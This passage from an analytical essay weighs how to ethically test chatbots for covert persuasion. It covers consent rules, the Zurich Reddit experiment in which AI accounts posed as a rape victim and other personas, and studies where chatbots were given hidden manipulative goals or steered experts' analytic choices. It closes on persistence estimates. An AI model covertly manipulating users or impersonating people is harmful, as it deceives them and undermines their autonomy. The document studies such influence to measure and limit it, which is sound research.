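American research ethics goes back to the Belmont Report of 1979, in which a national commission set out three principles: respect for persons, which is the basis of consent; beneficence, which means limiting harm and weighing it against benefits; and justice in choosing who bears the risks. The commission accepted that some studies have to withhold information, provided that the secrecy is truly necessary, that it hides no more than minimal risk, and that researchers plan to inform participants afterwards where appropriate.

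The US government turned these principles into binding regulations, known as the Common Rule. The text in force in June 2026, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), normally requires researchers to explain a study's purpose, procedures and foreseeable risks to each participant. A review board may waive consent, or approve a consent form that leaves things out, if it finds that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk,
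- researchers could not practicably do it otherwise,
- the change will not harm the participants' rights and welfare, and
- participants will receive further information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

(Another condition limits the use of data that identify people.) "Minimal risk" means that the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations.

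Some studies are exempt from most of these requirements. One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to do lasting damage, and the researchers must have no reason to think that people will find it offensive or embarrassing. A study that deceives its participants qualifies only if they are told beforehand that they will be misled about its purpose or kept unaware of it, and they agree to this.

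The regulation does not define "brief". An advisory committee to the US health department recommended a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day (HHS, 2017). In one of the committee's examples, nursing-home patients hear music in their rooms every night for two weeks. The committee considered the music harmless but the study too long to be exempt. In another, students use a simulated dating app on which a member of the research team rejects them. They agree to let the researchers withhold some of the aims, but the committee still considered the study ineligible for exemption because many students would feel ashamed or humiliated, both when they were rejected and when they learned the truth.

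The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate, so it often does not apply when a company tests its own chatbot with its own money.

### What the trials told people

Velez and colleagues told participants how long the basic-income study would last, what it paid and that they might see persuasive information. Review boards at Yale and Columbia ruled the study exempt. The researchers do not say which exemption applied, and eight weeks of hidden arguments would not be "brief" in the committee's sense. But the committee's advice is not law, and the federal rules may not have applied because a private funder paid for the study. The researchers set up instant alerts for unsafe conversations, but their ethics statement does not describe a debriefing, in which participants would have learned about the hidden instruction.

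Akbulut and colleagues hid more from their participants and explained more afterwards. In the finance and health experiments, they said participants were testing a new AI platform. In the policy experiments, they presented invented campaign groups as partners in the study and barred participants from leaving the browser window so nobody could look up the groups. At the end, everyone watched a video, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz on it. A Google DeepMind review board chaired by independent academics supervised the work.

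A quiz checks whether people have understood the deception, but not whether the chatbot's influence has worn off. The corrective conversations in the conspiracy experiments went further, reducing belief to below its starting level. A debriefing that works this well lowers the risk of a trial and should make it easier to approve. It also ends the trial, because researchers cannot measure how long covert influence lasts in people who now know about it, so a six-month follow-up would require leaving participants deceived for six months.

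### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In the covert Reddit experiment that Linch cites, researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the problem by not asking for consent. The experiment took place on r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a point, called a delta, to anyone who changes their mind. For about four months in 2024 and 2025, the researchers posted more than a thousand AI-written comments from accounts that looked like ordinary users. They randomly assigned each post to receive one kind of comment. For some posts, another model first guessed the poster's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers' instructions to that model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

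The researchers' draft reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. One account posed as a rape victim, and another as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They told their users in April 2025 and complained to the university. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced legal demands. The university's ethics committee had given the researchers non-binding advice to inform people as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university at first defended the project as useful and low-risk, though it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities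 before such studies.

The claim of low risk is hard to accept. If a staged rejection on a dating app is too humiliating to qualify for an exemption, the same concern surely applies to people who learn that the rape victim they had been talking to was an AI.

The lies and the lack of consent made the experiment more realistic, as Linch argues, but we cannot tell from the high success rate how much lower it would have been with consent. People on this forum had invited others to change their minds, and the lies may have helped to persuade them. The human commenters had also chosen which posts to answer, so the comparison with them was not randomized.

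### How knowing about the study changes the result

Two experiments from autumn 2026 show how much people's reactions can change when they know that a chatbot may be manipulating them.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they chose. The chatbot had a hidden harmful goal, such as getting someone who asked about managing money to make risky decisions. About half the participants saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw labels on replies that used a manipulative tactic, and could click to see the wording, the tactic and the hidden motive. Beliefs moved towards the chatbot's goal by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without these disclosures and by 3.3 points with them.

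No consent form gives people this much information. The labels came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, so they were based on what it was trying to do. When the researchers had another language model look for the tactics in the text alone, it agreed with human judges only slightly more often than expected by chance.

Only 4.6% of messages from participants who saw the labels challenged the chatbot's motives, and 40.5% offered no resistance. Researchers therefore cannot rely on accusations in the conversation logs to tell whether a consent form has made people wary.

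A consent form is closer to the warning that Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before a political conversation with a chatbot, some of their 3,208 American participants read a short warning that developers or users can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%).

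In the second experiment, some people were also told which side the chatbot would argue. This specific warning lowered the change by 3.5 points and the general one by 3.2, with no detectable difference between them. This suggests that staying vague about the subject may not keep participants unsuspecting, although the intervals were wide enough to include a moderate difference.

The 48% figure also depends on how the results are combined. Measured in points instead of percentages, the pooled reduction was 2.1, while people without a warning moved by 8.4 points on average, which would make the reduction about a quarter. This comparison is rough because the two averages weight the experiments differently, but it suggests that "about half" is less certain than its interval implies.

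Suppose that the consent form in the basic-income experiment weakened the covert effect by one of these proportions. Dividing the results by the share that remained gives the effect on people who had not read the form:

| Share of the effect removed by the consent form | Estimated effect without it | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.034 SD | 0.064 SD |
| 25% | 0.045 SD | 0.085 SD |
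| 48% | 0.065 SD | 0.123 SD |
| 78% | 0.155 SD | 0.291 SD |

With a safety margin of 0.10 SD, the chatbot would pass in the upper two rows and fail in the lower two. The verdict changes once the consent form removes more than 36% of the effect.

The true figure is probably below 48%. Orchinik and Rand's participants read the warning just before an openly one-sided conversation. Many of the voters had read the consent form weeks before the chatbot mentioned basic income, and the form said only that they might see persuasive information. Some people who read a warning about manipulation may also report less change because they think the researchers want them to resist. On the other hand, everyone in both warning experiments had already agreed to be in a study, so the experiments measure only the effect of adding a warning to that consent.

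Researchers could measure the effect of consent by randomizing the wording of the form. Half the participants would read that they might encounter persuasion, and the other half that the researchers would withhold some details until the end. But the basic-income experiment would have been far too small. If the form that mentions persuasion halved an effect of 0.068 SD, the two groups would differ by 0.034 SD, with a standard error of about 0.036. It would be easier to test both forms with a chatbot that argues more forcefully, and then assume that the wording matters as much for a subtle one.

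### What can make the effect too large

Taking part in a study can also inflate an effect. Researchers pay participants to be attentive, and participants may try to please them. Someone who has just spent ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for a policy can guess why the next question asks for their view of it, and may report slightly more agreement out of politeness.

Participants' politeness toward the researchers should matter more in open persuasion than in covert persuasion. The voters in the basic-income experiment did not know which answer would please the researchers, and those in the comparison arm answered the same questions under the same conditions. The overt conversation gave people a clear hint about what the researchers were testing, so politeness may explain part of its effect of 0.36 SD. In a trial of hidden influence, the larger bias is probably participants' wariness,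 which makes a system look safer than it is.

Paying participants mostly changes how many people the influence reaches, and a developer can correct for that with data on how people use the product at home. The wariness that a consent form creates changes how strongly the influence affects people. Usage logs are not enough to correct for this, because researchers would have to know how the same conversations affect people who have not read a consent form.

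### The limit on how much harm a trial can test

A stronger objection to these trials would hold even if consent had no effect on the results:

1. To test covert influence, researchers have to hide from participants what the system is trying to do.
2. They may hide it only if the participants face no more than minimal risk.
3. A certificate of safety matters most for serious harm, as when someone stops taking a medicine or loses their savings.
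4. A trial with minimal risk cannot show how often a system causes serious harm.

If all four premises are true, no ethical trial can test what matters most. Akbulut and colleagues accept much of this. They write that causing real harm in an experiment would not be defensible, and they used mild, apparent harms instead.

The rules in the eCFR let a board approve higher risks if they are reasonable in relation to the benefits and the importance of the knowledge. Cancer patients join risky drug trials on these terms, but they know the risks when they join. That knowledge seldom changes what a drug does to the liver, whereas a person who knows about a chatbot's hidden aim is harder to influence. Researchers who study manipulation therefore have to choose between testing mild harm in secret and testing worse harm openly, on people who are on their guard.

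The objection is weaker when the harm to each person is small. If a chatbot shifts one vote in a hundred, hardly any individual suffers, but the outcome of an election may change. Trials like the basic-income experiment can measure such effects directly. Akbulut and colleagues argue that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society.

The objection is also stronger against "cannot" claims than against "does not" claims. Testing whether a chatbot can talk real patients out of their medicine would mean instructing it to try, which no board should allow. Researchers could test whether it does so by default by randomly assigning people to use the ordinary product. If millions already use that product, a board could reasonably treat talking to it as a risk of daily life, and a large enough trial could then count serious harms as they occurred. For an unreleased system this reasoning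 is circular, because the board has to judge the risk minimal before the trial meant to measure it. Drug researchers handle a similar problem by starting with a few people and low doses and stopping at signs of trouble. Developers could likewise start with a few people and short conversations, and stop if problems appear.

### Ways around the limit

Researchers usually solve this by measuring a harmless stand-in, such as spending on the invented supplements in the DeepMind health experiments. But someone who spends a dollar on a sleep remedy might never stop taking a prescribed drug on a chatbot's advice. It is also possible that a patient who wouldn't buy the remedy would stop taking the drug after a chatbot had gained their trust over months. To check the stand-in, as with blood sugar in tests of diabetes drugs, researchers would have to show that chatbots that influence people more in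 harmless tests also do more damage in real life.

Researchers could reduce wariness by getting broad consent in advance. People could agree that sometime in the coming year a chatbot they use may try to influence them, on a subject the researchers will reveal afterwards. The exemption for benign interventions already allows this kind of agreement. In an HHS example, restaurant customers agree to a survey and learn only at the end that the researchers were comparing ways of suggesting a tip. A year-long trial would be too long for the exemption, so it would need a full review, and it could still pose no more than minimal risk if the consent form left out its purpose. It is also unclear whether suspicion would fade over a year. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a general warning was enough to protect people, but they measured its effect within a single session.

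Researchers could also describe the whole trial, including the deception, to a panel resembling the intended participants, and go ahead only if nearly everyone said they would be willing to take part. The participants would stay unaware. On r/changemyview, even a conversation with the moderators would have revealed the objections in advance. But the panel could not consent for the participants, because it is not their legally authorized representative under the Common Rule. A review board could use its answers only as evidence when deciding whether to waive consent. If 5% of the panel objected, a trial of 29,000 people would include about 1,450 who would have refused. Some people may also accept a deception in theory and resent it when it happens to them.

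Researchers can ethically study real incidents of any severity, because they do not cause the harm. Hospital records and users' own accounts include psychoses and suicides that no trial could risk. Such cases do not establish what caused the harm, but researchers can use them to choose milder effects to test in its place. For instance, if case reports often describe a chatbot discouraging people from talking to their family, a trial could measure whether a conversation with the chatbot makes participants less willing to ask a friend for a second opinion. That trial would pose little risk and would measure a step that comes before the serious harm.

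## Who takes part and who is missing

Researchers can measure a chatbot's effect only on the people who take part in their trial. To apply the result to everyone who will use the chatbot, a developer has to assume that participants react the way users do. But researchers reach only some people, and only some of those agree to take part.

### From 4.97 million invitations to 2,566 answers

Velez and colleagues recruited from official voter files, which list age, party registration and past turnout, so they could check how their participants differed from the people who never replied. Of the 4.97 million people they e-mailed, 7,099 began the first survey and 4,423 finished it and signed up for the chatbot. They randomly assigned 3,160 of those who stayed active, and 2,566 answered the final survey, about one in 1,900 of those invited.

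| Stage | People | Democrats | Republicans | Voted in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter files of the three states | About 37 million | 39.3% | 31.3% | 48.2% |
| Invited | 4.97 million | 43.1% | 26.3% | 45.5% |
| Began the first survey | 7,099 | 48.9% | 18.1% | 54.8% |
| Randomly assigned | 3,160 | 51.5% | 16.4% | 61.0% |
| Answered the final survey | 2,566 | 51.1% | 16.7% | 62.5% |

The share of Republicans fell most between the invitation and the first survey, because invited Democrats were about 1.6 times as likely as invited Republicans to begin it. The researchers' choices also had some effect on who took part. They could invite only voters with an e-mail address on file, and they left out nearly everyone with a Yahoo address because they doubted that the messages would arrive. Florida's file also records race. Black voters make up 12.4% of it but only 6.2% of the Floridians who answered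 the final survey, or about 36 people across all three arms. Average age hardly differed, at 48 among respondents and 51 in the files.

However, the relevant population is the chatbot's users, and many voters never use a chatbot. People who sign up for a new chatbot and keep using it may resemble its future users more closely than the average voter does. Researchers cannot check this against the voter files, which don't record who uses AI. The files also leave out minors, foreigners and unregistered adults, all of whom can use a chatbot.

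### Paid panels and professionals

Most researchers recruit more easily, from websites where people complete surveys and small tasks for money. Akbulut and colleagues recruited all their participants from such sites. Velez and colleagues recruited the 1,000 people in their preliminary test from one called Prolific. One overt conversation moved these 1,000 people by 0.56 or 0.82 SD, depending on the model, compared with 0.36 SD among the voters.

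Prolific's members may be easier to persuade, perhaps because they are used to reading carefully for pay. But the smaller of the two gaps, 0.20 SD, is only about two standard errors wide, and the groups differed in other ways. The voters had already answered questions about basic income many times over three months, which may have made their views harder to change. If panel members are easier to persuade, a panel trial gives a cautious upper bound on the effect on ordinary users. A developer would have to show that panel members are more easily swayed by each kind of influence, since people who take many studies may also be quicker to suspect a trick.

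*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin from October 2026, tested whether professionals are better protected from an AI system's influence. Its participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. Each analysed data with an AI coding agent and recommended whether an invented farming cooperative should expand an advice programme. The analysis required four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, and each had two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices afterwards, only 15% mentioned the agent.

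According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, neither research experience nor education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect. But with 50 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The difference between two halves of 25 would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, even if each person's four decisions were independent. Both options were also defensible, so deferring was fairly harmless, and the experts might have resisted bad advice. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

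Self-selection affected this trial as well. Another Chinese report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), gives the number of recruits as 61, of whom 11 chose to work without AI. The 86% figure therefore describes experts who were willing to use the agent. If the other 11 had used it and ignored its advice, they would have agreed with it half the time by chance, and the overall figure would have been about 80%. IT之家 also reports serious errors in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. That comparison isn't randomized, so the AI may not account for the whole difference.

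### Three countries, three sets of results

For each of their three subjects, Akbulut and colleagues measured two changes in belief and two in behaviour. All 12 measures differed detectably between at least two of their three countries, Britain, the United States and India. Comparing India with each of the other two countries takes 24 tests, and 22 of them found a difference. Britain and the United States differed on only 5 of 12 measures. (The study's text counts 14 comparisons between these two countries, but its table lists 12.)

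On policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their existing beliefs less often than participants from the other countries, but were more willing to act, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. A developer who measured only beliefs would therefore have ranked the countries differently from one who measured only behaviour.

These tests do not show that the chatbot's effect differed between countries. Akbulut and colleagues combined all three arms in each country, including the people who only read cards, so the tests compare how often people changed their minds or acted for any reason. Suppose 30% of British participants sign a petition after reading the cards and 35% after talking to the chatbot, while in India the shares are 50% and 55%. Indians sign far more often, but the chatbot adds 5 points in both countries. The materials also differed, since participants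 in each country discussed their own national policies and Indians chose between different investment funds than participants elsewhere.

Even so, a developer cannot assume that the effect is the same everywhere. A certificate based on American data should state that it covers the population of the United States. A company that releases the system in India needs Indian data or an argument for why Indians would react the same way.

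A system can pass on data pooled from several countries even when there are too few participants to show that it passes in each one. In the health experiments, participants could ask to consult an adviser about the supplement they had chosen. Across the three countries, 21.1% did so after talking to the chatbot under non-explicit steering and 20.4% after reading the cards. The upper confidence bound on the difference is 3.7 percentage points, so the system would pass with a margin of 5 points. Of the 3,189 participants, 838 were in India. If the shares were the same there and a third of those people were in each arm, the bound for India alone would be about 6.4 points, and the system would fail. Certifying each country separately therefore takes a full-sized trial in each.

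### Carrying a result to other people

If participants differ from users in known ways, researchers can correct for it. They estimate the effect separately for each type of person, then weight each estimate by that type's share among users:

effect among users = w₁τ₁ + w₂τ₂ + … ,

where τ₁ is the average effect on people of the first type, w₁ is their share of all users, and the shares add up to 1.

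The basic-income experiment provides an example with two types. Leaving aside the few neutral participants, about 65% supported a basic income beforehand and 35% opposed it. The covert effect was 0.022 SD among supporters and 0.057 SD among opponents. Weighting these by the participants' own shares gives

0.65 × 0.022 + 0.35 × 0.057 ≈ 0.034 SD,

the published result. The overt conversation had the opposite pattern, moving supporters by 0.42 SD and opponents by 0.22 SD. For users with a different mix of views, the estimates would be:

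| Share of users who oppose a basic income | Covert effect | Upper bound on the covert effect | Effect of one overt conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35%, as in the trial | 0.034 SD | 0.064 SD | 0.35 SD |
| 50% | 0.040 SD | 0.071 SD | 0.32 SD |
| 70% | 0.047 SD | 0.083 SD | 0.28 SD |
| 100% | 0.057 SD | 0.107 SD | 0.22 SD |

A trial with too few opponents would understate the covert effect and overstate the overt one, so researchers cannot tell whether an unbalanced sample makes an effect look too large or too small without estimating it separately for each type of participant. The difference between the two covert effects is smaller than its standard error, so it may be due to chance. The upper bounds assume that individual answers varied equally in both groups. The upper bound rises partly because the estimate rises and partly because the estimate depends more on a smaller group. With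 a margin of 0.10 SD, the chatbot would pass for a mixed population but fail for one made up entirely of opponents.

Reweighting works only if the trial included every type of user, because a type with no participants has no estimate to weight. Having very few participants of a type is almost as bad. A researcher could double the weight of the 36 Black Floridians to match their share of the state's voters, but the covert arm probably contained only about 16 of them, and doubling their weight would also double the effect of any unusual answers.

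Participants of each type also have to react like people of that type who did not take part. A Republican who answers a university's e-mail and then uses its chatbot for three months may be unusually trusting, and matching the number of Republicans would not correct for that. Velez and colleagues found a covert effect of 0.060 SD among people who trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who did not, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.38). Researchers can weight by trust, or any other trait, only if they measured it.

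Finally, someone has to know what share of users belongs to each group. A company knows which countries its users live in and how many hours they spend with the chatbot, but it usually doesn't know how they feel about a basic income. It would have to survey them, and some would not reply.

### Users whom no participant represents

Researchers keep some people out of trials. The voters in the basic-income experiment were all at least 18. In the earlier test about social media, the researchers instructed the chatbot to stop persuading as soon as a user showed distress or signs of a crisis. This precaution was sensible, but it means the test cannot show how persuasion affects people in distress. Akbulut and colleagues likewise leave the study of manipulation in vulnerable groups to future research. Isolated people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day may never sign up for a study that requires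 them to use a different one.

Suppose such a group makes up a share m of all users. Then

effect among users = (1 − m) × effect on the people represented + m × effect on the missing group.

For the yes/no vote on a basic income, the upper bound on the covert effect was 3.2 percentage points. If 1% of users are missing from the trial and all of them might switch sides, the bound rises to 0.99 × 3.2 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 4.2 points. A larger trial can reduce the first term but not the second. Even if researchers proved that the effect on everyone else was zero, they could not rule out an average effect of 1 point, so no trial without this group could meet a margin of 1 point.

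On the three-question index, nobody can move further than from one end of the scale to the other, which is about 2.9 SD. Starting from the trial's bound of 0.064 SD, missing groups of different sizes have these consequences:

| Share of users missing | Upper bound if the effect on them is unknown | Effect on them that would raise the bound to 0.10 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.093 SD | More than the scale allows |
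| 2% | 0.12 SD | 1.9 SD |
| 5% | 0.21 SD | 0.78 SD |
| 10% | 0.35 SD | 0.42 SD |

A developer could use the last column to argue that the result still holds. If 2% of people are missing, the covert remarks would have to affect them about five times as strongly as an overt conversation affected the voters, which is hard to believe. If 10% are missing, an effect slightly larger than the overt conversation's would be enough. An effect of that size is conceivable for people who confide in a chatbot every day, so the argument depends on how many such people there are.

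An average result can hide harm to a small share of users, and 1% of a billion users is 10 million people. The honest solution is to state in the certificate which groups were missing from the experiment, for example by limiting it to adults who are not in a mental health crisis. The developer then has to keep the excluded groups away from the system or protect them in some other way. Age checks may keep out many children, but screening at sign-up would miss a crisis that begins later.

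Records of ordinary use include the people trials miss. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found signs in one in 6,000 that the chatbot had distorted the user's actions. Like the other rates from real conversations, this one does not measure the chatbot's effect.

Researchers can also learn about a missing group by studying people increasingly similar to it. Velez and colleagues found larger covert effects among people who had used their platform most before the persuasion began, although they could not distinguish most differences between subgroups from chance. A trial could recruit many more heavy users, including lonely adults who are otherwise well, and test whether the effect grows with hours of use or with loneliness. If the effect did not grow, a large effect on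 the most isolated users would be less likely, though still possible.

### Simulated participants

A language model can play the part of a user whom researchers cannot recruit. It needs no consent and nobody gets hurt, so researchers can let the chatbot behave worse than they could with real people. Akbulut and colleagues created four such characters by combining high or low knowledge of the subject with high or low resistance to advice. The chatbot then tried to persuade them about public policy, and another model counted its manipulative tactics, as it had in the conversations with people:

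| Instructions to the chatbot | Replies to real people with a manipulative tactic | Replies to simulated people with a manipulative tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal and prescribed tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Hidden goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |

Akbulut and colleagues think the rates differ because simulated participants behave differently in conversation. The simulation still ranked the two sets of instructions correctly, and a developer could use data from real people to adjust the simulated rates. In the upper row, the simulated rate is 2.13 times the real one. Dividing the simulated rate in the lower row by 2.13 gives an estimate of 10.5%, not far from the real rate of 8.8%.

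This correction works for the chatbot's tactics, but a safety claim depends on the chatbot's effect on people, which is harder to simulate. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, GPT-4o's predictions accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how much people's ratings changed. GPT-4o could also use the real person's side of the conversation, which a developer would not have for someone who never took part.

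Simulated users are more useful for finding dangerous behaviour, such as the targeting of a few vulnerable users that Williams and colleagues found. A developer could write hundreds of characters who are lonely, very young or losing touch with reality, and check how the chatbot treats them. A harmful reply would be a reason to delay the release, whatever its effect on real people. But harmless replies would not show that real people in these groups are safe, because they may write differently from the invented characters and get different replies.

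Researchers would have to compare a simulated effect with the effect on real people before trusting it, but they have no such data for the missing groups. They could test the method on a group they do have data for, for instance by hiding the results for everyone over 65, simulating those participants, and comparing the simulated effect with the real one. If the method failed, they could rule it out for harder cases, but even if it succeeded, they would still have to assume that it works for children or people with psychosis, who may differ from the other participants far more than people over 65 do.

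## How long an effect lasts and whether it builds up

People go on using a chatbot after a trial ends. A reassuring result from an eight-week trial still holds in the ninth week only if the effect does not keep growing. To judge whether it will, researchers need to know how much of a conversation's effect lasts and how the effects of many conversations add up.

### What follow-ups have found

An AI's influence can last for months. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4 Turbo, a model that is now old. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. (The study's public data archive, *Data from* (2024), has contained a correction since September 2026, and its abstract now counts 2,044 people in the main analyses.)

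Political opinions can also stay changed for weeks. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, gave 811 Americans six minutes with GPT-4o to discuss US support for Ukraine. One version argued for keeping support at its current level, the midpoint of a seven-point scale, and the other affirmed whatever the participant already thought. The first version brought people 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the second. The effect was still detectable a month later in a disguised follow-up, which made it harder for participants to guess what answer Walter hoped for.

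Effects on votes are harder to follow because they are smaller. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and they report persistence for the American one. In it, over 2,300 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards Trump and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris. The researchers contacted the participants again more than a month later. These are the differences between people whose chatbot supported the candidate and people whose chatbot supported the opponent, with 95% intervals:

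| Outcome | Right after the conversation | More than a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Would vote for Harris | 3.1 percentage points (1.8 to 4.4) | 3.0 points (0.4 to 5.5) |
| Would vote for Trump | 2.2 points (1.0 to 3.4) | 0.0 points (−2.6 to 2.6) |

One effect seems to have lasted in full and the other to have disappeared, though both come from the same conversations. The intervals are about twice as wide at the follow-up as at the start, so chance could explain much of the difference.

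A more familiar figure, which the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* also gives, is that about a third of the effect lasted. Lin and colleagues got it by comparing each person's change right after the conversation with their change at the follow-up. For every point people moved at first, they were still 0.34 points from where they started (95% interval 0.23 to 0.44).

This method can find a lasting effect when there was no effect at all. Suppose the chatbot changes nobody's mind, but people place the slider a little carelessly. Someone whose settled view is 60 might enter 55 before the conversation, 60 after it and 60 a month later, and the method would count this as a 5-point change that lasted. Adjusting for the first rating, as Lin and colleagues do, does not solve the problem. If any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.95, the method will show that 0.95/1.95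 ≈ 49% of the change persisted, even with no effect. Lin and colleagues argue that few outside influences could intervene in the eight minutes between the first two ratings, but careless slider placement can change a rating without any outside influence.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this flaw. By that comparison, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

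The longest series of follow-ups comes from the preliminary test in which Velez and colleagues had their chatbot defend social media. They measured attitudes once while the instruction was active and six more times after removing it:

| Weeks after the first measurement | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 SD | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.101 SD | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.062 SD | 0.040 |
| 6 | 0.067 SD | 0.042 |
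| 7 | 0.083 SD | 0.042 |
| 8 | 0.060 SD | 0.043 |
| About 9 | 0.027 SD | 0.043 |

The first figure is the 0.168 SD reported earlier, on a scale that allows comparison between surveys. Each week, between 81% and 90% of the effect remained, depending on which later survey is compared with the first. The last estimate is not significant, but its upper confidence bound is 0.098 SD, so more than half of the original effect could have remained.

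The effect also lasted longer on some of the five questions than on others, which the average does not show. People's overall judgement of whether social media does more good than harm soon returned to normal. But eight weeks later they were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. That effect was 0.105 SD, down from 0.187 SD at first. A trial that asked only for overall opinions would have missed this lasting mistaken impression of the science.

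### What the cancelled survey would have shown

Velez and colleagues cancelled the survey they had planned for four weeks after the first final survey, so nobody knows how long the covert and overt effects on views about basic income lasted.

The tenfold gap between the overt and covert effects could have shrunk over time, because the overt effect of 0.36 SD was measured before it had time to fade. If it had dropped to 26% of its original size in a month, as the effect on candidate preference did in the American election experiment, it would have been about 0.09 SD. The covert effect might have dropped less, because its measurement already included several weeks of fading.

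A regulator would also want to know how long a covert effect lasts after a company removes the hidden instruction that caused it. If the effect disappears within a month, withdrawing the system mostly repairs the damage. If it persists, users keep opinions that the company gave them, and the regulator has a reason to require a stricter margin before release.

### How small effects add up

Suppose each week of use adds an effect d, and a fraction r of the accumulated effect survives to the next week. The total is d after one week, d + rd after two and d + rd + r²d after three. After T weeks it is

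d(1 − rᵀ)/(1 − r),

which approaches d/(1 − r) if use continues indefinitely.

With d = 0.01 SD and r = 0.95, the effect is 0.067 SD after eight weeks and 0.20 SD in the long run. The eight-week figure is just below the upper limit of the 95% interval for the covert effect (0.069 SD), though slightly above the one-sided bound (0.064 SD). Judging by the final survey alone, a company that kept the instruction running might therefore eventually have moved its users more than half as much as one overt conversation does.

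The weekly surveys make that scenario unlikely. Under it, the effect would reach 0.060 SD by the seventh week, but the upper confidence bound in the weekly surveys never exceeded 0.056 SD. These surveys included only one of the three questions, so the comparison assumes that the effect on that question is about as large as the effect on all three combined.

The weekly estimates would not have revealed slower growth. With d = 0.005 SD and the same r, the effect would have risen from 0.005 SD in the first week to 0.030 SD in the seventh. The standard error of each weekly estimate was nearly 0.02 SD, so this rise would be hard to distinguish from no rise. The effect would reach 0.034 SD after eight weeks, equal to the published estimate, and 0.10 SD in the long run.

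How far the result extends beyond eight weeks therefore depends mostly on r. This table projects the covert effect to a full year, starting from either the estimate or its upper bound:

| Share surviving each week (r) | Effect after a year, from the estimate of 0.034 SD | Effect after a year, from the upper bound of 0.064 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.047 SD | 0.088 SD |
| 90% | 0.059 SD | 0.112 SD |
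| 95% | 0.094 SD | 0.177 SD |
| 99% | 0.179 SD | 0.337 SD |
| 100% | 0.221 SD | 0.416 SD |

With a margin of 0.10 SD, the chatbot passes for a year only in the first row. The limit is an r of about 88%, which falls within the range of estimates from the social media test, 81% to 90%. Opinions about social media may also fade at a different rate from opinions about basic income. The covert effect itself may have faded quickly, since it was larger among people who had more recently given the assistant an opening to mention basic income. It was 0.122 SD for openings on the day of the final survey, 0.059 SD for those within the past week and 0.034 SD among everyone, though the people with recent openings had selected themselves.

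The formula also assumes that every week adds the same amount. In the experiment, the later weeks probably added more, because Velez and colleagues changed the home page to bring up economic subjects. Over a longer period, d might shrink as users hear the same argument repeatedly, or grow as they come to trust the chatbot.

Researchers could measure r within the trial by turning off the hidden instruction halfway through for a randomly chosen half of the covert arm. But if the effect at the end were 0.034 SD for those who kept the instruction, it would be about 0.015 SD for the others with an r of 0.95 and 0.012 SD with an r of 0.85. No affordable trial could detect that difference. Researchers would need to use a more forceful chatbot, and a developer would then have to assume that the effects of gentle hints fade at the same rate as those of strong arguments. Without good evidence on r,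 a certificate should expire after about as long as the trial lasted.

### Attachment and dependence

Repeated use may affect people's attachment to a chatbot more than it affects their opinions. Someone who misses the chatbot will probably talk to it more, which gives it more chances to influence them on other subjects.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. To make the model warmer or colder, they used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it wrote. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in a relationship, while the cold ones behaved like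 tools. They randomly assigned each person to one of five steering strengths, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations.

A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session and answered questions again a month later. Within each group, these are the differences between people with warm and cold versions, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | After one session | After four weeks of sessions |
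|---|---|---|
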